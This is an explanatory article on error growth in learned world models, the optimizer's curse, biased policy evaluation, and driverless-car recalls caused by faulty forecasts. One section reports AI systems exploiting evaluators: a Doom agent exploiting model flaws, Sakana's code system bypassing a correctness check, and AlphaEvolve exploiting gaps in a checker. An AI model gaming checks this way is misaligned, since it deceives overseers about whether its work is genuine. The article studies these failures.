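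Squared error can still be good enough if the value function is smooth, meaning that nearby states have similar values. Suppose the value predicted by the model changes by at most one point per metre and the average one-step error is 1 cm. Each step then contributes at most 0.01 points, and the total over the effective horizon is about 1 point out of 100. Jiang gives linear control as a case where squared error works in theory and practice, because the value functions are quadratic and squared error matches the likelihood under Gaussian noise.

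Smoothness is not guaranteed, though. *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) derived a limit on value error for a simplified problem with only one action. According to Luo and colleagues, this limit holds only if γL is below 1, where L here is the smaller of the real system's stretching factor and the learned model's. At γ = 0.99, at least one of the two factors must be below about 1.01, so there is no guarantee if both are 1.1. Value can also change abruptly, as when a difference of a few centimetres turns a near miss into a collision.

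Jiang offers this as one possible explanation and supports it with mathematics but no new experiments. The explanation is persuasive because it accounts for both the successes and the failures, and it fits Lambert and Pister's finding that the system's dynamics matter most.

### Data that cover the policy's actions

The lemma uses the average error over the states and actions that the new policy produces, but developers measure error on recorded data. To bound the first error using the second, they need data that includes those states and actions often enough, a condition called coverage. If no state-action pair is more than C times as common under the policy as in the data, the average error under the policy is at most C times the recorded average.

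Suppose full-lock steering makes up one in 10,000 recorded moments, and a new emergency policy uses it in one moment in ten. C is then at least 1,000. A model that is completely wrong about full-lock steering, with an error of 2 each time, adds 0.0002 to the average error on the recorded data. Under the new policy, the same mistakes add 0.2, which is 20 times the error that already made Jiang's form of the bound uninformative. If the data contain no full-lock steering, no finite C exists.

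Training a model on more data can reduce its errors even when behaviour differs from what was recorded. Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *When to Trust Your Model*, trained models on data from one policy and measured their errors under later policies. Error rose as the policies moved away from the original, but more slowly for models trained on more data.

Coverage also limits a method that seems to avoid compounding errors, which is to run the model along a recorded sequence of actions and score only the rewards it predicts. Researchers informally call this the MuZero loss, after the DeepMind program. Jiang shows that it can require data covering whole sequences of actions, even in a deterministic world where the data cover each step well. If the data come from choosing between two actions at random, a particular 20-step sequence turns up about once in a million runs.

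When the environment is random, this loss can be lower for a wrong model than for the true one. In Jiang's example, the first move leads to state A or state C with equal probability. Going left earns a reward of 1 in A and 0 in C, and going right earns the reverse. The true model samples its own next state, which matches the real one only half the time, so its expected squared error is 1/2. A false model that always leads to a state B, where either move earns 0.5, has an expected squared error of 1/4. But the false model predicts a value of 0.5 for the best policy, left in A and right in C, when the true value is 1.

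### Asking less of the model

One practical response is to stop simulated runs early. Janner and colleagues start runs from states recorded in the real environment, continue each for only a few steps, and train the policy on many of these short runs instead of a few long ones. Their first theoretical bound, taken literally, implied that the best length was zero, which means not using the model at all. A positive length became worthwhile only when their analysis used the model's error under the current policy, which their measurements suggested was lower than they had assumed in the first bound.

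They tested the method on simulated robots, using a physics simulator as the real environment. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, the best schedule lengthened the rollouts from 1 step to 15 during training. Single-step rollouts kept much of the benefit. Rollouts of 200 steps were still fairly accurate but trained worse policies, and 500-step rollouts were too inaccurate for effective learning. On Ant, a four-legged robot, the method needed 300,000 steps in the environment to match what a leading model-free method achieved with 3 million.

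The best rollout length can be very short. *Learning to Allocate Incentives for Incentivized Advertising via Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses one-step rollouts because its model of how users respond to advertising incentives became substantially less accurate after one or two steps. Most methods use between 1 and 20 steps, according to *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025). Its own method continues each rollout until the model's estimated uncertainty crosses a threshold. This allows long rollouts where the model seems reliable, but it depends on a good uncertainty estimate. When a rollout stops early, another estimate, usually a learned value function, must cover the remaining steps, and it can be wrong too.

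Another response is to predict several steps ahead at once. Asadi and colleagues trained a separate function for each distance, so that one predicts the state after two actions and another the state after three. Every prediction starts from the original observed state, so the model never receives its own output. In their bound on value error over H steps, this reduces the multiplier on the main term from H(H − 1)/2 to H − 1, or from 28 to 7 for eight steps. A second, typically smaller term stays the same. On three standard control tasks with a look-ahead of up to eight steps, the multi-step model consistently matched or beat a one-step model at estimating values.

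Using the models to choose actions on Lunar Lander helped most midway through training. Early on, the models were too poor to help much, and later the learned value function was good enough without them.

Predicting many steps ahead directly is harder to learn than predicting a single step. According to *Beyond Myopic World Models* (2026), direct prediction has the better guarantee if its error at the endpoint is below the value given by the growth formula, e(L^H − 1)/(L − 1). In the earlier example, with L = 1.1, a direct prediction 50 steps ahead only has to be within 11.6 metres. With L = 0.9, it has to be within 10 cm, so chaining may well be the better choice.

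A compromise is to predict in blocks of several actions. *Scalable Offline Model-Based RL with Action Chunks* (2025) compared blocks of 1, 5, 10 and 25 actions. Increasing the block size from 1 to 5 to 10 reduced prediction errors and improved policies, most clearly in rollouts of 50 and 100 steps. Blocks of 25 reduced the prediction error further but did not improve performance. The number of possible action sequences grows exponentially with block length, which made the policy and the value function harder to learn.

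Developers can also leave the model unchanged and have the planner give less weight to distant rewards. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, generated 1,000 random decision problems, each with ten states and two actions. They scored every policy with a discount factor of 0.99, an effective horizon of 100 steps, but let the planner use a lower one. When the planner learned its model from 5 to 50 short recorded runs, the best planning discount factor averaged between 0.4 and 0.65, a horizon of about two or three steps. The best discount factor rose as the data increased.

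Jiang and colleagues explain this as overfitting. With a discount of zero, the rewards alone determine the best policy, so errors in the predicted transitions cannot affect the choice. As the discount rises, more policies could be optimal under some set of transitions, and a planner with little data is more likely to pick one that fits the errors in its model. A planner with a short horizon ignores delayed consequences, but that probably mattered little here, because random transitions soon erase the effect of any one action. A car approaching a blocked junction, however, needs to look more than two or three steps ahead, unless each step is long.

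The same pattern appeared in RockSample, a standard exploration problem in which the planner had an accurate model but could run only a limited number of simulations. An intermediate search depth always scored best, and the best depth increased as the number of simulations rose from 5,000 to 100,000. The paper also tested cross-validation as a practical way to choose the discount. This method plans with a model fitted to one part of the data and scores the resulting policy in a model fitted to the rest. Its results were close to those of the best fixed discount at every amount of data.

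### How far current world models can run

Recent video models can produce hundreds of frames, but frames are not comparable to decision steps. A frame may cover a small fraction of a second, while one step in the advertising model covers a user's response to an offer. *PAN* (2025) measured several world models over one to nine successive actions. All of them became less consistent as the sequence grew, though at widely varying rates, and doing well on a single step did not guarantee stability over nine.

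How much errors grow also depends on which errors are counted. *Nano World Models* (2026) gave a model four real frames from the shooting game *Counter-Strike* and had it generate 46 more, one at a time. The model preserved the broad layout of the scene and the camera movement, but errors built up in details such as the weapon's appearance, which may or may not matter for a given decision. More computation per frame reduced the error throughout the generated sequence.

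Other designs reduce the number of times the model has to build on its own output. *Most of the Way There* (November 2026) describes a model that generates robot video in blocks of 124 frames. Each new block receives a compressed record of the end of the previous one, together with the original image, which gives the model a fixed point of reference. A video of 1,240 frames needs nine handovers between blocks, compared with more than a thousand if the model generated one frame at a time, though errors can still arise within a block.

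Training can target the drift directly. *LIVE* (2026) adds a cycle-consistency objective, which penalises a model if it cannot get back from its own generated frames to known ones. It reports stable video far beyond the lengths used in training. *WorldCycle* (2026) applies a similar idea to testing as well. The camera follows a path that should end where it began, so any difference between the first and last views is an error that can be measured without a real recording of the route. Its tests use matched paths of 125, 253 and 381 frames, which separates the effect of length from the difficulty of the task.

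A return test is not sufficient on its own, because a model that ignored every action and kept predicting the same image would pass it perfectly. Some trained models do nearly ignore actions. In a block-pushing task, *Nano World Models* compared three versions of its model that used different image encodings. Two of them barely responded to the robot's actions, and planning with them failed completely.

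## Why the best-looking option is usually overrated

Even if a model's estimates are unbiased, it will tend to overrate the option a planner picks. The planner picks the option with the highest estimate, which may be highest because the option is good or because the model overrated it. Smith and Winkler (2006) named and proved this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*.

As before, write V for true values and V̂ for estimates, a* for the best option and â for the one the planner picks. Assume that the estimates are unbiased, meaning that the errors for any given option would average zero over many repeated estimates. V̂(â) is at least as large as V̂(a*), because the planner picked it, and V(â) is no larger than V(a*), because a* is the best. Subtracting gives

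V̂(â) − V(â) ≥ V̂(a*) − V(a*)

The right side averages zero because a* doesn't depend on the estimates. The left side is the amount by which the planner overrates its choice, so its average is zero or more. That average is positive whenever errors can change which option ranks first.

The size of the effect is easiest to work out for K equally good options whose estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with standard deviation s. Set their true value to zero, and let F(x) be the probability that one estimate falls below x. All K fall below x with probability F(x)^K. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, uses this to derive the average of the highest estimate:

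average overestimate = ∫ x K F(x)^(K−1) f(x) dx

where f is the density of a single estimate. For two options this comes to s/√π.

| Options compared | Average overestimate of the winner |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56s |
| 3 | 0.85s |
| 10 | 1.54s |
| 100 | 2.51s |
| 1,000 | 3.24s |

Searching more options with the same model therefore tends to raise the winner's predicted value, even though every option in this example is worth the same. In a real problem, a wider search may also find better options, but part of the apparent improvement still comes from selecting options that the model overestimates.

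The effect is smaller when the options differ in true value. With three options whose true values are one s apart, the overestimate falls from 0.85s to 0.54s, and the planner picks the best option 73% of the time. With a gap of two s, the overestimate is 0.21s and the planner picks the best option 92% of the time. These overestimates come from Smith and Winkler's (2007) correction of an error in their simulation. The original paper gave 0.22s and 0.05s, which made the curse seem to fade much faster than it does.

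Errors that options share cause less overrating than independent errors do. Suppose two equally good options each have an even chance of being rated ten points too high or ten points too low. If the errors are independent, at least one option is rated too high 75% of the time, and the planner overrates the winner by five points on average. If the errors always match, the average overrating is zero. If they are always opposite, the winner is always rated ten points too high.

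### When the overestimate changes the choice

Gelman (2026), in *The optimizer's curse*, points out that the curse does not mean the optimizer is making bad decisions. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, separate false expectations from bad choices with an identity:

V̂(â) − V(â) = [V̂(â) − V(a*)] + [V(a*) − V(â)]

The last bracket is regret, which is zero when the options are equally good. The only harm is then a false expectation, but this can still do damage when a planner looks several decisions ahead. The planner picks the option with the highest estimated value at each decision, so overestimates of later choices inflate the value of the earlier choices that lead to them. A car might keep its speed as it approaches a junction because its best emergency manoeuvre looks safer than it is.

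Regret appears when some estimates are noisier than others. Suppose a car's model correctly values braking at −100 and also evaluates nine swerves, each truly worth −130. The model was trained on few swerves, so its estimates of them have a standard deviation of 40. The highest of the nine estimates will average about −71, and the car will swerve 90% of the time. If it had considered only one swerve, it would have made that mistake 23% of the time. Considering more swerves here leads to worse choices as well as higher estimates.

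### Shrinking the estimates

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each estimate as a noisy measurement and combine it with a prior, which is a distribution describing what such options are usually worth. If the prior has mean m and standard deviation τ, and both the prior and the noise are normal, the corrected value is

corrected value = α × estimate + (1 − α) × m, where α = τ²/(τ² + s²)

Shrinking barely changes a precise estimate but moves a noisy one most of the way towards m. Suppose the prior for swerves has a mean of −130 and a standard deviation of 30. With s = 40, α is 0.36, so an estimate of −71 for a swerve becomes −109, and the car brakes. It would now swerve only if an estimate exceeded about −47, so it would swerve 16% of the time instead of 90%. If every option had the same prior and the same noise, shrinking would lower the top estimate but leave the ranking unchanged.

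The correction works because a corrected value is the average true value of an option given the estimates, and the planner's choice depends only on those estimates, so choosing adds no bias. But this holds only if the prior and the noise level are right. Ben-Haim asks where the necessary distributions would come from, and the forum post *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* argues that Bayesian corrections are often unrealistic when people understand the uncertainty poorly.

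One answer is to estimate the prior from the other options. Berman and colleagues note that this is unreliable when there are few of them, and that it can underrate an option that really is far better than the rest. Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, tested this approach on 167 experiments at Meta that the company had repeated on new samples. Shrinking every result by the standard formula brought the first estimates 12% closer to the repeat results on average, and a version that shrinks extreme results less brought them 21% closer. In simulations where very large effects were more common than the prior assumed, the standard formula could do worse than no correction.

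*Optimizer's Information Criterion* (Iyengar, Lam and Wang, 2023) presents a correction that doesn't require a prior. It approximates the bias introduced by optimization and subtracts it. In a test with 40 investments and 100 observations, the uncorrected average overstated the performance of the chosen portfolios, while five-fold cross-validation understated it. The corrected figure was close enough to the true performance to identify the best setting.

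### Flaws that a search will find

Shrinkage treats error as random noise of known size, but a simulator bug can produce the same error on every run. Suppose a simulated car stops instantly when it clips a kerb at one angle. The measured noise will be close to zero, so shrinkage will barely change the estimate. A planner that searches millions of steering sequences for the shortest stopping distance will probably find this bug, because it produces the best score, while a planner that compares five manoeuvres may never encounter it.

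*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects many such cases from researchers who evolve designs through simulated selection. Some simulated swimming creatures reached impossible speeds by twitching in a way that accumulated errors in the physics calculations. In another project, researchers tried to evolve a program that would stop landing aircraft gently. The evolved program applied a force large enough to wreck a real aircraft, but it received a perfect score because the number overflowed and the simulator recorded the force as almost zero.

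Learned simulators have the same weakness. In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained an agent to dodge fireballs in the shooting game *Doom* entirely inside a model learned from recorded play. In early experiments, the agent found a way of moving that stopped the model's monsters from firing at all. When the researchers set the randomness of the model's predictions low, the agent survived for an average of 2,086 steps out of a possible 2,100 inside the model, but only 193 in the real game, slightly fewer than an agent moving at random. More randomness made the flaw harder to exploit. At the best setting, the agent survived for 918 steps in the model and 1,092 in the game. Still more randomness made the model too difficult to learn from, and the real score fell to 753.

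Recent systems have exploited other kinds of automatic evaluator. In February 2025, Sakana AI announced a system that used language models to write faster code for graphics processors. Outside users found that some of the supposedly faster code was slower, and the company acknowledged that the system had found a flaw in the evaluation program that let it avoid the correctness check. *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) reports similar behaviour from AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that improves programs by repeated revision. When a checker tested a condition only at selected points rather than everywhere, the system could find answers that exploited the gaps between those points.

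### Gains that did not exist

A policy that exploits small errors spread across thousands of ordinary decisions can look like a plausible improvement, so it can be harder to spot than an outlandish simulated creature. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) examines how researchers measure such improvements. "Winner's curse" is an older name, from auctions, for the same kind of bias. The paper identifies 55 articles published in *Management Science* between 2015 and 2024 that fitted a model to data, used it to optimise a decision and reported the resulting gain. Of these, 53 estimated the gain with a fitted model, including 35 that used the same model that had chosen the policy. The sample covers one journal and only articles that presented a gain as a main result, so it doesn't show how common the practice is elsewhere.

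Bastani and colleagues studied how badly this can mislead in US refugee resettlement, where agencies decide which location each refugee goes to. In 2018, Kirk Bansak and colleagues proposed an algorithm that predicts each refugee's chance of finding work in each location, then searches for the assignment with the highest predicted employment. Published estimates of the gain from such algorithms range from 22% to 75%.

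Bastani and colleagues built a synthetic version with 43 locations in which no assignment could help. Each refugee's chance of finding work was

½ × (a score for the refugee) + ½ × (a score for the location)

With every location full, swapping two refugees changes who is likely to find work but not how many people are. The researchers trained models on 33,000 simulated refugees, optimised the placement of 1,000 others, and repeated the evaluation 250 times. Boosted decision trees, the type of model used in 2018, produced false gains of around 60%. Two other types of model produced smaller false gains but did worse than the boosted trees in other versions of the simulation.

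Many of the surveyed papers defended their method by citing the model's accuracy, which is an average over the decisions recorded in the data. If R(x, t) is the amount by which the model overrates action t for person x, the error in the reported result is the average of R over the actions that the new policy chooses, and the optimizer tends to select actions with a high R. Calibration has the same limitation. Even if 40% of all recorded cases that a model gave a 40% chance of success did succeed, the cases that an optimizer selects can succeed much less often.

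Randomised data and sample splitting don't solve the problem either. In sample splitting, researchers choose a policy with one model and judge it with another trained on separate data. Bastani and colleagues give an example in which a treatment's benefit rises steadily with the dose until 99% of the maximum dose, then falls to zero at the maximum. The data cover all doses at random, without noise and in unlimited quantity, and the model is a straight line. Its typical error is less than 6% of the greatest possible benefit, but the optimizer picks the maximum dose, for which the line predicts 99.5% of that benefit and the true benefit is zero. A second model fitted to separate data is the same line, so it makes the same error.

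A more flexible type of model could represent the drop, but such models need regularisation to keep them from fitting noise. Suppose there are two towns, and a refugee's outcome depends only on a personal score x, as b × x, wherever she lives. Nearly everyone in the data went to town B, so it is hard to tell from the data whether x matters in both towns or only in B. A common kind of regularisation divides the effect equally between these two explanations, giving b/2 to each. The model then predicts the full effect in town B, where both halves apply, but only half of it in town A. Refugees with negative scores therefore appear to do better in A, so the optimizer sends them there and reports a gain that doesn't exist. Separately trained models divide the effect in the same way, so their predictions agree. With enough data from town A, the error would disappear.

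### Evaluating a policy without a model

If past decisions involved chance, developers can evaluate a new policy using only outcomes that really occurred. Inverse propensity weighting (IPW) looks at the people who happened to receive the action that the new policy would have chosen. If Yᵢ is person i's outcome and pᵢ is the probability that the old process would give her that action, the estimate for N people is

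(1/N) × sum of Yᵢ/pᵢ over the people who match

Someone with a 1 in 43 chance of matching appears in the sum once in 43 times on average and is given a weight of 43 when she does, so the estimate is unbiased. This requires that the probabilities are known and that none is zero for an action the new policy uses. Developers must also choose the policy without seeing the outcomes used to test it, and one person's placement must not affect another's result.

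The drawback of IPW is its high variance. If all 43 locations were equally likely, only about 23 of 1,000 refugees would match. An employment rate of 34% measured on 23 people has a 95% margin of error of about 19 percentage points. In the synthetic study, IPW was correct on average, but individual estimates varied too much to be useful.

Bastani and colleagues sent their criticism to the researchers behind the algorithm, who responded with model-free estimates for real refugees. *Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices* (Bansak, Paulson and colleagues, 2026) first returns to the original data, in which 33.7% of refugees found work. The fitted model had predicted a gain of 13.2 percentage points. IPW gave 14.2 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.4 to 28.8. Augmented IPW, which corrects the model's predictions using its weighted errors on refugees whose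 actual assignment matched the algorithm's, gave 9.6 points (−4.5 to 23.6). If the assignment probabilities are right, a bad model makes this second estimate less precise but doesn't bias it.

Across ten combinations of data and method, every estimated gain was positive, although six of the 30 confidence intervals extended below zero. Bansak and colleagues conclude that the curse did not drive their original results. They suggest that regularisation may have made their models underestimate the differences between locations, which would counteract the curse. The evidence favours a real gain, but the ten combinations reuse much of the same data, and the intervals are too wide to establish how large the gain is. A true gain of five points would fit the original data, and it would mean that the model had predicted more than twice the true benefit. The two papers are compatible, since Bastani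 and colleagues say explicitly that their simulation does not show that the real algorithm is ineffective.

The variance is higher for a system that makes many decisions in a row, because recorded runs rarely match a new policy's actions for a whole sequence. This is one reason developers combine simulation with a few real trials.

Another approach is to choose a policy whose benefit the available data can confirm. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2025) considers both a policy's expected gain and its expected z-score, the estimated gain divided by its standard error. The policy with the highest expected z-score stays fairly close to the old one, because the data contain few records that match a very different policy's actions. It chooses actions probabilistically, shifting the old policy's probabilities most where the predicted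 difference between actions is large and outcomes vary little. Any increase in expected gain beyond this policy's reduces the expected z-score.

In simulations, this method found policies whose gains passed a significance test in cases where simply maximising the predicted gain did not. It still depends on a fitted model to decide where to depart from the old policy, so a bad model can lead it to choose a useless policy. But the test uses outcomes that played no part in choosing the policy, so a useless policy will usually fail it.

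## Forecasting other road users: recalls and measurements

Most of the errors described so far come from simulations and controlled experiments. Driverless cars provide cases from public roads, because manufacturers in the United States must report safety defects to the federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). In several of these reports, manufacturers attribute the defect to a wrong forecast of what another vehicle would do.

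### From observed motion to a plan

In many driving systems, one component detects nearby road users, another forecasts their movements, and a planner uses the forecasts to choose the car's path. In *Closing the Loop*, Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues (2025) tested several forecasting networks. Each network predicted a road user's next six seconds of motion from one second of past motion for that road user and its neighbours, along with the road layout and the state of the traffic lights.

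A forecasting network usually outputs several possible trajectories, each with a probability. For a car creeping out of a driveway, it might give a 70% chance that the car pulls out and a 30% chance that it stops. A simple planner keeps only the most probable trajectory and relies on frequent replanning to correct mistakes. A contingency planner prepares a plan for each trajectory but makes all the plans identical for the first few moments, so the autonomous car can observe what the other driver does before committing to one plan.

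This arrangement can fail in several ways. If the network puts nearly all its probability on one future, a contingency planner will give the others little weight. An object may also move in a way that fits no pattern the software can represent. Other drivers also react to the car. If it starts to merge because its software predicts a gap, the driver behind may brake and create the gap, or speed up and close it.

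### Three recalls over wrong forecasts

In March 2023, a driverless Cruise car in San Francisco ran into the back of an articulated bus, which has two sections connected by a joint. The car detected both sections as the bus pulled out from a stop, but the rear section then hid the front one, and the bus slowed. According to Cruise's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023), the software predicted that the hidden front section was still moving forward and that the rear would follow it. The planner therefore braked too late, although the rear section was in view and slowing.

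The fault came from a ten-week-old software release. Cruise updated all 300 affected vehicles two days after the crash and finished its investigation four days later. It told the regulator that the problem would not recur, but did not describe the tests behind that conclusion.

In December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup backwards with the pickup's front wheels turned, so the pickup travelled at an angle and partly in the next lane. A Waymo car in that lane mispredicted the pickup's motion and hit it. The tow truck kept going, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Nobody was hurt. The repetition suggests a systematic error that every car running the same software would share.

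NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) does not give the path the software predicted or state whether either car braked. Waymo reported that it had "developed and evaluated" an update and installed it on all 444 affected vehicles by 12 January 2024, but it did not describe the evaluation.

In April 2025, an empty Zoox robotaxi collided with a car in Las Vegas. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025) describes the fault as arising above 40 mph (64 km/h), when another vehicle edges out of a driveway and then stops. The software could make an "inaccurately confident prediction" that the vehicle would continue into the robotaxi's lane. The planner chose a path based on that prediction and could not respond in time when it proved wrong. A path that avoids where a car is expected to go may pass through the place where it stops, so predicting that the car will pull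 out is not always cautious.

Zoox paused its driverless service after the crash. Two days later, it concluded from simulation and analysis that the fault occurred only above 40 mph, and it resumed service on slower roads. It did not confirm the root cause until the following day. Zoox then tested an update in simulation and on test vehicles with human drivers aboard, and installed it on all 270 affected vehicles by 17 April.

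### The Uber crash in 2018

A much more detailed record exists for a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona. An Uber test car was travelling at about 45 mph at night when a woman pushing a bicycle crossed the road ahead of it, outside a crosswalk. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, reconstructed what the car's software predicted.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
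|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and unknown | Alternating between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

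The software predicted paths by combining an object's recent positions with a typical goal for its class, such as following the lane for a vehicle. Whenever the classification changed, the software discarded the recent positions, so it kept losing the evidence that the pedestrian was moving steadily across the road. If it had assumed that she would keep walking, it would probably have predicted in time that she would enter the car's path.

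The software could brake at up to 7 m/s² and had to build up to that rate gradually. Based on the recorded speeds, stopping within these limits would have taken about 42 metres. At 2.6 seconds before impact, the car was about 50 metres away, but it was only about 22 metres away when the software predicted a collision.

The software then suppressed braking for one second, a delay Uber had added because it feared false alarms. The car hit the woman at 39 mph and killed her. The operator, whose job was to intervene, had been streaming a television show on her phone. The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity.

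Uber had also disabled the emergency braking that Volvo had built into the car. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, that system avoided the pedestrian in 17 of 20 variations of her movement and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Late braking could therefore have prevented the collision or made it less severe, despite the forecasting failure. After the crash, Uber changed its software to keep an object's recent positions when the object was reclassified, and to brake as hard as the system's limits allowed even when braking could not prevent a collision.

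### When recognition or priorities are at fault

Waymo's 2026 recalls involved different problems. In April, an empty car on a 40 mph road detected floodwater it might be unable to cross, slowed and kept going. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers 3,791 vehicles and describes the defect as slowing without stopping. It doesn't explain whether the software underestimated the danger or gave it too little weight. As an interim remedy, Waymo kept the cars away from places and weather where such floods were likely.

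In April and May, several Waymo cars entered closed stretches of freeway. On 18 May alone, seven drove between cones into lanes with active construction in the San Francisco Bay Area. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which covers 3,871 vehicles, attributes this to the cars failing to recognise construction zones, wrongly prioritising the avoidance of other hazards, or both. Waymo finished installing a fix in June. According to Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, it issued another recall in November, over closed freeway lanes and over junctions where people direct traffic by hand. By then it had suspended freeway service nationwide. Better forecasts of other cars' movements would not help a car that fails to recognise a closed lane.

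An earlier Waymo recall involved both forecasts and priorities. Waymo designs its cars not to obstruct priority vehicles, including school buses. In August 2025, it released software that changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the change caused some cars that had stopped for a school bus with flashing red lights to drive on, because the software determined that they might be blocking the bus or another priority vehicle.

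Waymo updated all 3,067 affected vehicles by 17 November 2025. The software now prioritizes staying stopped for the bus over getting out of the way, so a wrong prediction about what the bus driver intends should no longer be enough to make the car move.

But the incidents continued. In December 2025, CBS News' *Waymo recalls more than 3,000 vehicles over faulty software* reported that the school district in Austin, Texas, had counted 20, including one that led to a citation after Waymo said it had fixed the problem. The NTSB is investigating another Austin incident, from 12 January 2026. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a query into whether the fix was adequate, covering 2,895 vehicles. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* quotes the agency's reason, that "a majority of incidents occurred after" the remedy date. Waymo responded that it had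 made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*.

The fix may have reduced the rate of incidents even though most of them happened after it. The faulty release was in wide use for only about two months before the fix was complete, and about a year has passed since then. To find out whether the rate fell, investigators would need to know how many stopped school buses the cars encountered in each period. Some cars did keep passing stopped school buses after the fix, whether because of the same fault or another one.

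These filings all give the number of vehicles with the affected software, but not how far those vehicles drove or how often they encountered the situation that triggered the fault, so readers can't calculate a failure rate. Waymo called the towed-pickup configuration exceptionally rare without giving a figure. The filings also omit wrong forecasts that caused no trouble, and they rely on the manufacturer's diagnosis. They can show that forecasting errors cause collisions, but not what share of collisions those errors cause.

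A few recalls also do not show that driverless cars are more dangerous than human drivers. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) reports that, according to Waymo, its cars have 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers in the cities where it operates, and that independent analyses support the claim that its cars are safer. It also reports that the cars were covering 2 million miles a week, which was one reason NHTSA thought other school-bus incidents had probably gone unreported.

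### Measuring the distance from the recorded path

Developers don't have to wait for crashes to measure forecasts. They can give a network the start of a recorded scene and compare its prediction with what each road user did next. If (xₜ, yₜ) is the true position at step t and (x̂ₜ, ŷₜ) is the predicted one, the average displacement error (ADE) over T steps is

ADE = (1/T) Σₜ √[(x̂ₜ − xₜ)² + (ŷₜ − yₜ)²]

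The final displacement error (FDE) is the distance at the last step alone:

FDE = √[(x̂_T − x_T)² + (ŷ_T − y_T)²]

Both are in metres. Neither depends on the direction of the error, so placing a pedestrian a metre too far back on the pavement counts the same as placing her a metre too far into the road.

When a network predicts several trajectories, usually six, researchers often score only the one closest to the actual path. This version, minADE, ignores the probabilities, so a network could give the correct trajectory a 1% chance and still get a perfect score. The overconfidence that Zoox described would not show up in minADE if one of the six trajectories had the other car stopping.

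### Better forecasts and better driving

In *What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?*, Tran, Wu and colleagues (2023) put eight forecasting methods into a simulated car and drove 50 scenarios with each. They scored the driving on safety, comfort and speed. With both planners they tried, a method's average displacement error (ADE) on recorded data did not correlate significantly with its driving score.

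Their main explanation for the mismatch was that other road users react to the car. Each forecasting method makes the car behave differently, which changes what the others do, whereas in a recording their behaviour is fixed. Tran and colleagues attribute 77% of the mismatch to this effect with one planner and 70% with the other. When they instead measured ADE during the simulated drives, it correlated strongly with driving performance. But measuring ADE this way requires driving the car, at least in simulation, so it cannot replace a driving test. The results also come from only eight forecasting methods.

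Computing time also affected the scores. A method that assumes everyone keeps a constant velocity takes about a millisecond, while LaneGCN, a neural network, takes 24 milliseconds. In real time, the constant-velocity method scored 0.753 out of 1 and LaneGCN scored 0.637. When the experimenters slowed the simulation thirtyfold to give the planner more time, the scores were 0.761 and 0.742, respectively. A more accurate forecast can make driving worse if it leaves the planner too little time to use it.

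Bouzidi and colleagues removed the effect of other drivers' reactions by replaying recorded traffic, which does not respond to the car. They chose 50 scenes in which the car had to interact with another road user, and paired each forecasting method with each of two planners, one that uses a single trajectory and a contingency planner that uses several. The driving score in the last column runs from 0 to 1.

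| Forecasting method | minADE while driving (m) | Collisions, single-trajectory planner | Collisions, contingency planner | Driving score, contingency planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect forecast | 0 | 12% | 2% | 0.881 |
| Wayformer | 0.87 | 14% | 6% | 0.837 |
| MTR | 0.94 | 12% | 8% | 0.818 |
| MTR-Mini | 0.98 | 16% | 2% | 0.850 |
| Simple motion rules | 1.52 to 2.93 | 18% | 4% | 0.748 |

Even with perfect forecasts, the single-trajectory planner crashed in 12% of scenes, so changing the planner made more difference than changing the forecasting method. With the contingency planner, MTR-Mini did better than the full MTR despite having 86% fewer parameters. Each collision counts for two percentage points, so the difference between 2% and 8% is only three crashes and could easily be chance. Driving with the contingency planner stayed good until the forecast error exceeded about 1.3 metres,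 and further accuracy gains among the better networks brought no clear benefit.

The two studies had different results on consistency, meaning how little a forecast changes from one moment to the next. Bouzidi and colleagues found that unstable forecasts were associated with poor driving when the planner used a single trajectory, because the planner kept having to change its plan. Tran and colleagues found only a weak relationship. The studies used different planners, which may explain the difference.

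A larger test, with 9,059 real-world scenarios, also found only a weak relationship between ADE and driving performance. *Measuring What Matters* (Da, Isele and colleagues, 2025) argues that a forecast at a busy junction should cover everything another road user might plausibly do, while accuracy matters more on a quiet highway. Its score estimates how critical a scene is, then gives more weight to the spread of the predicted trajectories in critical scenes and to displacement error in simple ones. This score tracked driving performance better than displacement error alone. But spread is useful only if the extra trajectories are plausible, since a planner that must avoid every imaginable movement may never enter the junction.

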